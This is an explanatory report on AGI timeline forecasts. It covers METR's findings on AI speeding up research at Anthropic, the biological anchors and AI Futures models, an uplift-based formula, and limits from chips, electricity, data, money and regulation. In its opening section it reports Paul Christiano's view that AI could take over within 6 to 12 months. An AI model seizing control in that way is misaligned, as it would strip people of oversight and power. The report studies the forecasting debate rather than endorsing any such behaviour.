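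### How forecasters reacted

Like the AI Futures Project, several well-known commentators moved their forecasts earlier after METR's report. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave three days of talks about the situation and then discussed it on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the conversation, Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. He wants companies to pause until they are much better at making AI safe and secure. Patel also moved his forecast earlier.

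Mowshowitz changed his mind less, because he had already believed what the companies said about their own progress. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development. He also thinks some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

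These revisions add little independent evidence because they mostly respond to the same report about the same company. The report is stronger evidence because METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so they were probably not looking for it. They had reasoned that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out and that progress depends heavily on growth in computing power.

The reactions also concern the next year or two, so even if Christiano or Mowshowitz is wrong by five years about automated research, it would still arrive before 2035. Assuming that the acceleration will continue would be a more serious mistake. If progress settles at METR's lower figure of 1.3x, the nine years to the end of 2035 will bring less than 12 years of progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz warns that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can dramatically change when things happen.

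## Models that compute an arrival date

Some forecasters calculate an arrival date by combining trends in computing power, AI capability and research speed. The date can't be more reliable than the numbers they put in, but other people can see which numbers affect it most and try different ones.

### Biological anchors

The best-known early model is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors". Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, and when developers could afford it. Nobody knew how much it would take, so Cotra made several guesses based on comparisons with biology. One was that an AI as intelligent as a person would need about as much computing capacity as a human brain. Cotra took a weighted average of the guesses and compared it with projections of spending, chip prices and improvements in algorithms. The median date was around 2050.

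Most of the model has held up well, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). Cotra's projections of spending and chip prices were close, so the report more or less predicted today's boom in data centres. The big mistake was assuming that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. Getting a thousand times as much out of the same chips takes 26 years at 30% a year, but just over six at 200%.

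Cotra had warned that this was the least researched part of the model. The estimate came mainly from Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress towards transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has trained yet. But later research showed that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet.

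In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Reasons for the update included surprisingly fast progress and a lower bar for what counts as transformative. One commenter asked about newer evidence that the efficiency of algorithms doubled every year, rather than every two and a half years as in Cotra's model.

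In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043. With the actual growth in computing power and algorithms, Davidson's version gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), even though the model's basic idea has not changed.

### From automated coding to automated research

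*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* introduced the AI Futures Project's model in December 2025. The model starts from what AI can already do instead of comparing AI with the brain. It tracks progress in effective compute, the computation used to train an AI, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

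In the model's first stage, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks as effective compute grows, until an Automated Coder can do them all. Before that point, the tasks that people still have to do slow down the rest. Adding coders also has diminishing returns. With the default settings, 100 times as much parallel coding labour makes coding only about ten times as fast.

In the second stage, which ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, AI develops research taste. The modellers estimated that a top researcher gets about 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as a median one.

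Automated researchers then improve AI without human help, passing top-expert-level AI on the way to superintelligence. Their speed depends on whether their taste improves faster than the remaining problems get harder. A reader who discussed the model with its makers summarised its central equation, which can be written as:

growth rate of S = research taste × experiment throughput / S^β

S is the efficiency of AI software, and β sets how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Experiment throughput depends on coding labour and the chips available for experiments. If a doubling of S raises research taste more than it raises the difficulty of finding improvements, the next doubling takes less time, even with no extra chips or coding labour.

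With Lifland's median settings from December 2025, and counting only improvements in research taste, each doubling in research speed takes 20% longer than the last. If the first takes a year, the next two take about 14 and 17 months. In the earlier model published with *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last, so after a first doubling of a year, the next two would take about 8 and 6 months. If that continued, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 40 months. The modellers don't rule out such runaway growth, and doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations with Lifland's settings.

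What an Automated Coder would mean for 2035 depends heavily on how quickly superintelligence follows. The median simulation took five years to get from one to the other. Lifland personally expected two years and Kokotajlo one and a half, partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production.

### Dating the Automated Coder

To produce a date, the modellers must decide how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. They originally extrapolated METR's time horizons until they reached a length at which AI could replace a company's programmers. But nobody knows that length. Kokotajlo first put it at three years, at 80% success, and later at one year, while Lifland's estimate was about 130 years. The date depends just as much on the shape of the curve. Kokotajlo's settings in December 2025 put the Automated Coder's arrival in 2029 if each doubling of the horizon was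 easier than the last, and in 2034 if every doubling was equally hard.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two alternatives. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold with every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or roughly tenfold a year. The forecasters then guess how much revenue a company would have when it first automated coding. Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers, as well as on AI capabilities.

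The other alternative is the project's favourite. It uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. The surveys at Anthropic showed that uplift is hard to measure, but it is easier to say how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide than how long its time horizon would be.

A simple version of this method needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1x means that AI provides no help, so the formula assumes that uplift minus one, the extra speed from AI, doubles at regular intervals:

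months to Automated Coder = D × log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

U₀ is today's uplift, U₁ is the uplift at which coding counts as automated, and D is the doubling time in months.

Kokotajlo put today's uplift at 2x, a compromise between the 1.04x to 1.2x found in METR's later study and the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported in April. In those staff surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus one grew 12-fold, doubling about every two months. Correcting for an unusually strong new model gave a doubling time of three and a half months, which Kokotajlo lengthened to five because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt thought growth was slower. He set the threshold for an Automated Coder at 20x.

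With these inputs, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months at five months per doubling. Counting from August 2026 puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028. The table shows how the date changes with different inputs when the threshold stays at 20x.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Months | Automated Coder arrives |
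|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 5 months | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2x | 10 months | 4.2 | 42 | Early 2030 |
| 1.2x | 10 months | 6.6 | 66 | Early 2032 |

Lowering today's uplift from 2x to 1.2x removes four fifths of AI's current contribution but delays the Automated Coder by only a year. The doubling time matters more because the whole wait scales with it. Even so, with Kokotajlo's other inputs, the doubling time would have to be more than two years for the Automated Coder to arrive after 2035. Someone who expects a longer wait therefore has to doubt that uplift will keep growing exponentially, and changing the inputs can't settle whether it will.

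The full model allows growth to speed up as AI takes over more research, and each forecaster adjusts the result. These were their August forecasts for an Automated Coder, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives them:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
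| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three used the same model, but their 90% dates are up to 40 years apart. Kokotajlo was more than 90% confident that an Automated Coder would arrive by 2035. The other two were not, in Halstead's case after deliberately lowering the model's figure. They disagreed much more about how long it might take if something went wrong than about how soon it could arrive.

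### How the dates have moved

The next table shows Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts over time, with Kokotajlo's first in each cell. A dash marks a missing figure. The April 2025 dates for coding refer to a "superhuman coder", a somewhat harder milestone than an Automated Coder.

| Forecast made | Automated Coder | Superhuman AI Researcher | Top-expert-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 / 2030 | – | 2028 / 2031 |
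| July–August 2025 | – | – | End of 2029 / 2033 |
| November 2025 | – | – | 2030 / 2035 |
| December 2025–January 2026 | About the end of 2029 / 2032 | 2031 / – | December 2030 / January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 / mid-2030 | – | About mid-2029 / mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 / January 2030 | End of 2028 / about 2030 | – |
| November 2026 | – | 2027 / 2027 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

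Several newspapers exaggerated the delay in 2025. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says they compared the most likely year from the old forecast with the median from the new one. The mistake was easy to make because the project hadn't published its old medians prominently. Even in August 2026, Lifland told AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were what its authors thought most likely, but didn't specify whether that meant the median or the mode.

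Even so, Lifland's median forecast for top-expert-level AI moved from 2031 to 2035 in seven months, while AI kept improving. Lifland attributes the first two years of the delay to corrections to the timeline model and to METR's finding that AI had slowed developers down, and the next two to early results from the new model. Kokotajlo also moved his forecast later, after a discussion with Greenblatt and because events were running behind the scenario.

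### What was wrong with the AI 2027 model

The timeline model published with *AI 2027* had two versions, which gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. In 2025, the blogger titotal objected to the model's faster-than-exponential growth curves. On such a curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last, so the horizon becomes infinite by a fixed date and the starting point hardly matters.

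For example, suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Starting from a one-hour horizon, AI reaches 2,000 hours, a working year, after 41 months. Starting from a horizon a thousandth as long, 3.6 seconds, it takes 53 months. A thousandfold error in today's horizon would change the date by only a year. If every doubling took six months, the same error would change it by five years.

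The modellers chose these curves because they expect AI to eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. Its time horizon would then be infinite, which steady doublings can never reach. One reader of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* objected that this argument is about the units used to measure AI and doesn't show that AI will improve any faster. If horizons rise more steeply with capability than expected, AI reaches a one-year horizon at a lower level of capability. The model then predicts an earlier date for the Automated Coder, even though the AI is no better at coding.

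Lifland replied that a very long horizon is direct evidence that AI can automate coding. That reply would hold for a measured horizon, but the model only extrapolates one. The data don't clearly favour an accelerating curve either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested several curves on four measures of AI capability. Three had sped up, and the best fit for those was two separate straight lines, the second steeper than the first. That looks more like a single jump in the rate of progress, apparently due to reasoning models, than continuing acceleration.

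Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted some of titotal's points and paid a $500 bounty for them. They maintained that the errors didn't overturn their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* discusses one of the errors. The model incorrectly filled in the values for how much AI would speed up research between 2025 and the arrival of a superhuman coder, so the speed-up grew too quickly.

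The AI Futures Model corrected this and several other problems. With Lifland's median settings and an accelerating curve, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a smaller speed-up before the milestone, partly because the old model did not account for discoveries getting harder to make. Three other changes each added another year: slower projected growth in chips and staff, the need for chips to run experiments, and new estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow. The modellers said that these improvements to the model had changed their views more than new evidence about AI had.

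The headline dates in April 2025 depended heavily on modelling choices that the forecasters later rejected. The model was therefore poor evidence for 2027, though that date may still have been a reasonable guess.

### Why the dates moved earlier in 2026

The forecast changes in 2026 came mostly from new evidence, unlike the delays of 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives METR's revised task set and strong results from new models as the main reasons for the April changes. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for horizons from five and a half months to four, and Lifland cut his to four and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one because of Claude Opus 4.6. In the same period, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

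By August, the forecasters also had early results from P-Zero Research's test of research taste. These suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. In response, Lifland assumed that AI's research taste would improve slightly faster. The Automated Coder dates moved about half a year earlier.

The November revision was much larger, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues used that assessment to derive the 1.7x speed-up from AI. In August, the chance of that speed-up had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. Lifland had also given only a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027. He now thought that the harder milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

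The forecasters checked this conclusion with several simpler calculations:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
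| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but most of the methods use data from Anthropic, so they would probably all be wrong if its recent acceleration turned out to be temporary.

The last method is the most fragile. Choosing the simulations that match new evidence is reasonable if the model is basically right and the world followed one of its less likely paths. But the model gave the observed result less than a 4% chance, which is also a sign that the model may be wrong. The forecasters looked for the error and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2x in May, the predicted dates became later. Tadepalli's lower estimate of AI's contribution, 1.4x, would also favour slower simulations.

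Mowshowitz criticises the revision for a different reason, arguing that forecasters who needed METR's report to move their dates should have moved them months earlier. But November's dates are not the consensus, even among the people who worry most about AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most of them still think extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

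### How much of the result is judgement

The AI Futures Project has always said that many of the model's settings are intuitive guesses. Some are extremely uncertain. For example, the 90% range for how fast research would go if a company had unlimited coding labour but no more chips runs from 2 to 201 times today's speed. The modellers used a survey of just 12 people to help check how much research taste varies between good researchers and the best.

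People who choose a model's settings can also unintentionally steer it towards the date they already expect. The forecasters admit that this may have happened in August, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing. Lifland, however, saw the simple uplift model's results before setting the uplift inputs.

This weakens one of Kokotajlo's arguments. He was struck that the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods all gave nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. He had guessed the inputs without calculating the results, so he probably didn't force them to agree. But he chose the inputs for all three methods, and all three use the same projections of chips and staff and assume that progress will continue its recent trend over the next few years. If progress stalled, all three dates would be too early.

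The projection of computing power is especially important. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that horizons grow in proportion to computing power and applies OpenAI's projections of its future supply. AI then reaches 80% success on month-long tasks seven years later than it would if the old trend continued. The AI Futures Model allows for slower growth in chips, but its dates depend on how severe a slowdown the forecasters expect.

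A detailed model may not forecast better than extending a trend line. One reader of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argued that a forecaster in 1990 would have predicted computer chips better by extending their improvement over time than by modelling the investment behind it. Another cited a study of 62 technologies by Nagy and colleagues, in which costs tracked total production slightly better than the passage of time. The two methods did almost equally well because production usually grew exponentially. They will give different dates for AI only if investment stops growing at its recent pace, or if AI does so much of the research that human effort no longer determines its speed.

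## What could slow progress before 2035: chips, power, data, money and law

Investment in AI can't keep growing at its recent pace until 2035. The computation used to train the best models has grown more than fourfold a year, and at that rate companies would run out of chips, money or researchers well before then. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (updated October 2026) argues that the years to about 2030 are unusually likely to bring AGI, because AI should advance fastest while computation and research staff are growing fastest. If AGI hasn't arrived when that growth slows, the chance of it arriving in any given year should fall, unless AI can by then do enough of the research, or earn enough money, to keep progress going.

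### Why the chance may peak

At 4x a year, computation grows 256-fold in four years. At 1.5x a year, the same growth takes nearly 14 years.

Suppose computation grows 4x a year through 2028 and 1.5x a year after that. It would double a total of four times in 2027 and 2028, then only about four more times in the seven years to the end of 2035. If each doubling had a 10% chance of bringing AGI, the annual chance would be 19% in the first two years and 6% after that. The total chance by the end of 2035 would be 57%, with more than half of it before 2029. The 10% is invented and real growth would slow more gradually, but with a constant chance per doubling, the annual chance is always highest before growth slows.

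The weak point in this argument is the assumption that progress depends on how fast effort grows rather than on how much effort there is. Even after a slowdown, AI companies in 2034 would have far more chips and researchers than they have now, and one of those researchers might have the missing idea. 80,000 Hours replies that each discovery makes the next one harder, so steady progress needs an exponentially growing workforce. Davidson made a similar assumption when he counted each fixed percentage increase in effort as one trial.

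If there is no major pause, 80,000 Hours very roughly estimates a 40% chance that AI with transformative effects arrives in the next few years, a 30% chance that it arrives later but before 2036, and a 30% chance of everything else. That makes 70% by the end of 2035, though the writer says the figures can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

### Chips and memory

Training computation for the best language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI figures compiled by the investment writer Shayne Heffernan in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*. Epoch AI attributes growth over a slightly longer period to more chips (1.7x a year), longer training runs (1.5x) and faster chips (1.4x). Training runs can't keep getting longer at that rate, because a three-month run would grow to almost ten years by 2035. More chips and faster chips together give only 2.4x a year.

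The leading companies have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That is growth of about 4x a year, while the world total tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15% to 20% of the computing power in operation. If they started with 20% and their computing power kept growing 4x a year while the world's grew 3x, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

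That supply is still growing quickly. In the year to mid-2026, the combined peak speed of all AI chips rose 2.6x and their capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6x, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch AI's estimates. Capacity for agents grew faster because agents need a lot of fast memory, which newer chips have. Epoch AI expects slower growth from here. Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the H200's capacity for running agents, but its successor will have only about 2.2 times the GB300's.

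The firmest limit is chipmaking machinery. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures all the leading AI chips, which already use about half of its most advanced capacity. Once they use all of it, TSMC can make more only by building new factories, which need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. 80,000 Hours, citing the chip analyst Dylan Patel, says that ASML's maximum output might allow chip production to grow by just 20% a year from 2029. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, computing power would grow about 1.5x a year.

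Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* forecasts a similar slowdown, with growth in AI chips, measured by the power they draw, falling from about 2.2x a year now to 1.25x by 2031. It assumes that half the capacity of ASML's most advanced machines goes to AI, and notes that high-bandwidth memory and chip packaging could also limit production. The two estimates are not independent, since both rely on Patel and on work by the AI Futures Project.

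Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt estimate a much higher limit in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*. They looked at shortages of skilled workers and concluded that chip factories are unlikely to provide more than 10^36 operations in total by 2034. That is about 50 million times the largest training run that 80,000 Hours expects to be possible in 2028, so this limit rules out only scenarios that need an extraordinary amount of computation.

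Construction time could slow growth before any of these ceilings. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, written in 2025, estimates how long a company must wait for more computing power as its investment grows:

| What the company needs | Investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
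| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| An upgraded chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase adds about a year, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster of chips from about 2030 to about 2035. Spending shows little sign of this so far. OpenAI's spending on computing power grew 2.2x between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and its president has since testified that it would triple in 2026, to $50 billion. Builders can also finish faster than usual. xAI completed its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

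### Electricity

In January 2026 the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice as much as New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Europe 2031 forecasts that, even with a slowdown, chipmakers will produce chips needing another 373 gigawatts by 2031. By comparison, total US generating capacity is about 1,230 gigawatts.

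80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and cites a RAND estimate of 8.4%. Another tenfold increase would bring their share to 40% or more. AI companies could afford to pay two or three times the current price, because electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI. But power stations take time to build even at higher prices, and regulators or a shortage of electricians could delay construction. Electricity therefore seems more likely to delay growth by a few years than to stop it.

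### Data and researchers

Reinforcement learning has eased concerns that AI companies will run out of text to train on, because a model can now produce its own training data. For example, developers can give a model 100,000 mathematics problems, keep the solutions that a program confirms are correct, and train the next model on them. The next model can solve harder problems, which provide more data.

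This works best where a computer can check the answers. For work such as business strategy, developers can use another AI as the judge, but training then takes longer and needs more computing power. The AI Futures Model assumes that data will improve in step with algorithms. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland expects data shortages to make an Automated Coder arrive slightly later than the model forecasts.

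Companies can also no longer scale up reinforcement learning rapidly by giving it a larger share of their training computation. That share was tiny in 2024 and is now the majority, according to 80,000 Hours. A company that uses 1% of its training computation for reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold without buying more chips, but once the share passes 50%, it can't even double the amount that way. From now on, computation for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total training computation.

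Research staff have grown quickly too. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 in March 2025. At that rate it would employ well over a million people by the end of 2035. 80,000 Hours thinks the field can keep expanding until about 2030 but will then start to run out of talented people, unless AI can replace them. It estimates that if the growth of both staff and computation slowed dramatically, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven.

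### Money

Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Over the first nine months of the year, their investment came to 2.3% of US GDP. If it kept growing by 118% a year, it would exceed today's US GDP within five years.

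Analysts expect it to level off long before that. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows investment by the largest data-centre companies rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying near that level until 2030. But such forecasts have been much too low before. In late 2025, the consensus for 2026 was $527 billion, according to Goldman Sachs.

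Computing power would keep growing even if spending stayed flat, because chips get cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has improved by about 30% a year historically and 49% a year since 2023. At those rates, the same budget would buy 8 to 24 times as much computing power in 2035 as in 2027. Epoch AI therefore sees no reason to expect progress to stall in 2029. But once the leading companies have no more of other people's chips to take over, they could keep increasing their computing power 4x a year only if the industry more than doubled its investment every year. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

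Revenue is the best reason to think investors will keep paying. 80,000 Hours estimates that the leading AI developers together now earn about $100 billion a year. Their revenue grew 3x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at a rate of 5.5x in the first nine months of 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output also appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, and renting AI chips became about 30% more expensive in early 2026.

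80,000 Hours guesses that AI earning $10 trillion a year would be close to AGI. AI revenue would reach that level in about four years if it grew 3x a year, or in under three if it grew 5.5x. But four years of 5.5x annual growth would bring it to about $90 trillion, not far below the world's annual economic output. So this trend, too, must slow by about 2030, whether or not AGI has arrived.

For now, AI revenue is about an eighth of what the largest data-centre companies invest each year. The comparison is a little unfair, since data centres last for years and also run other services. Even so, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now invest more than their operations bring in, so they depend on outside capital, whereas a year ago the biggest technology companies could pay for their AI investments out of profits.

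AI could get around some of these limits by doing more of the research itself, and METR saw nothing at Anthropic that was likely to stop progress in the next year. But automated researchers would still need chips. Even after AI automates research, limits on how much work can be done in parallel could delay runaway progress, according to a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*.

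### Laws and agreements

The most direct political threat to the growth of computing power is a ban on new data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in the House in June. The bill would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on approving AI products, protecting workers and choosing sites. Heffernan (2026), in *The Week Ahead on Wall Street*, doubts it will become law within two years. Democrats won both chambers in November, but counts available a few days later put them well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto.

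States and towns have moved faster. New York enacted a pause in July, and in November voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots. Goldman Sachs estimated that Democratic wins in state and local elections could lead to short-term moratoriums affecting about 45% of planned capacity. Companies can build elsewhere, so these measures would probably delay them by months more often than years.

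Some company leaders want a way to slow down. In a 2026 joint statement published by Jack Clark of Anthropic, people from leading AI companies wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its plan would slow research, make AI companies more transparent and spread power among more companies and countries.

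A pause by American companies alone might not delay AGI for long. Heffernan reports in *United States vs China* (2026) that experts put the US lead at about six and a half months. But the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the lead would be about 13 months if Chinese companies didn't train their models on the output of American ones. A pause would leave Chinese companies with less to copy, so the delay could be longer than the current lead suggests.

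Export controls on chips affect who builds AGI first more than when it arrives, because they slow the companies that are behind. But Ord suggests in Forethought's essay that by 2035 the controls may have helped China get ahead by pushing it to build its own chip industry.

### Wars and crashes

An invasion of Taiwan would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories and cut off the supply of leading AI chips. In February 2025, Metaculus users put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at 25%. 80,000 Hours expects that AI companies would keep making progress for a while with their existing chips, and that new US factories could restore supply within a couple of years. A war might also lead governments to invest heavily in AI.

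A financial crash is easier to imagine. The railway, electricity and dot-com booms all ended in downturns (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*). On 5 November 2026, fears of data-centre moratoriums helped push an index of chip companies' shares down 12% in a day. A crash wouldn't remove existing data centres, but 80,000 Hours thinks it could delay larger training runs by several years.

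### How forecasters allow for delays

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treated regulation and war as tests that AI must pass, with a 70% chance of passing each. Treating them this way overstates the effect of a temporary delay. If all progress stopped for three years, the hypothetical forecaster from the start of this report would give AGI a 41% chance by the end of 2035 instead of 51%, because AI would then be only as advanced as it would otherwise have been at the end of 2032. A 25% chance of such a halt would lower the overall forecast only to about 48%.

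Most leading forecasts, including those of the AI Futures Project and 80,000 Hours, leave out deliberate slowdowns. The AI Futures Project considers this more informative than guessing how likely they are.

Anyone who adds the chance of a slowdown back in should not treat it as independent of AI progress. A war over Taiwan could happen whether AGI is two years away or twenty, but governments are most likely to restrain AI when AGI seems close. A short pause then would make little difference to whether AGI arrives by 2035. If AGI would otherwise arrive in 2028, governments would have to hold it back for more than seven years to delay it past 2035, and keep rival countries from building it.

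## Whether current methods lack something essential

Some researchers think existing methods lack something that more chips and money can't provide. If they are right, test scores could keep rising for years while AI remained unable to do most people's jobs. These researchers disagree about what is missing, so they also disagree about how long it will take to find.

### Five things that might be missing

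The most general argument is about undiscovered ideas. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on reducing existential risk, makes it in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski. It runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas.
2. A computer doesn't contain those ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge.
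3. There is no strong evidence that researchers already have all or most of them.
4. So nobody can say with confidence when AGI will arrive, and its probability should be spread over a long period.

Benson-Tilsen thinks evolution was well suited to finding such ideas. A change to the brain spread or died out depending on how well animals with it did over their whole lives, so evolution could favour a change that helped only after 20 years of thinking. AI developers get most of their feedback from much shorter tasks.

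The third premise matters most. To support it, Benson-Tilsen says that models do poorly on truly new problems, need far more data than people, and don't connect what they know the way a person with the same knowledge would. A child largely works out the concept of a chair alone and then learns the word for it, while a language model, in his view, copies the concept from people's writing.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta in late 2025 to start a company, argues that acting sensibly requires a world model, which predicts the result of each possible action, and a way to plan by comparing those predictions. He thinks text contains too little information about the physical world to teach a system such a model, so a system trained mainly on text will lack one, however large it is. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest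 language models get from text.

LeCun also argues that mistakes accumulate. A language model writes one token (a short piece of text) at a time. If each token has a probability e of sending the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)^n. With an e of 0.1%, that probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens but only 0.005% for 10,000. The argument is weakest in assuming that mistakes are irrecoverable, because a model can often notice a mistake and go back, especially if it can run a program to check its work.

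The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that the biggest gap is learning on the job. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to build small AI tools for producing his podcast, and found it hard to get ordinary human-like work out of the models. New employees become useful by learning from months of mistakes, but a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, don't change while people are using it. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in Transformer, explains that developers can't simply let the weights change, because new learning tends to overwrite what the model already knows. People avoid this partly because the brain's hippocampus stores new memories separately.

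One possible way round this is to give the model a record of everything that has happened on the job. If an employee takes six months to become useful, a model might need only a context window (the material it can take in at once) that holds six months of experience. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) doubts that an ever-growing record is practical, and notes that people compress what they learn, which helps them apply it elsewhere. Researchers at the companies have been more hopeful. According to Transformer, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In late November, Dwarkesh Patel still said that the models lacked basic learning abilities.

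Another argument is that reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a computer can check, and most work can't be checked that way. Patel adds that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a model can attempt it thousands of times under identical conditions. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project. A computer can also easily check whether an agent has bought the right item on Amazon, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising at its checkout. Patel thinks this helps explain why AI has been slower to learn to use a computer than to write code.

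Developers can work around that problem by building copies of popular websites, but they can't copy an election or a new company's first five years. Each attempt takes months or years and happens only once. People can learn from a handful of such experiences, but Patel estimates that models learn from examples during training about a millionth as efficiently as people do, so a handful is far too few for them.

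AI companies are betting that models trained on enough checkable tasks will develop general skills that carry over to everything else. The evidence so far is mixed. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of the year AI would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Researchers have much less data on messy work, though they have tested AI on simulated vending-machine businesses and had it manage a real café and shop. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

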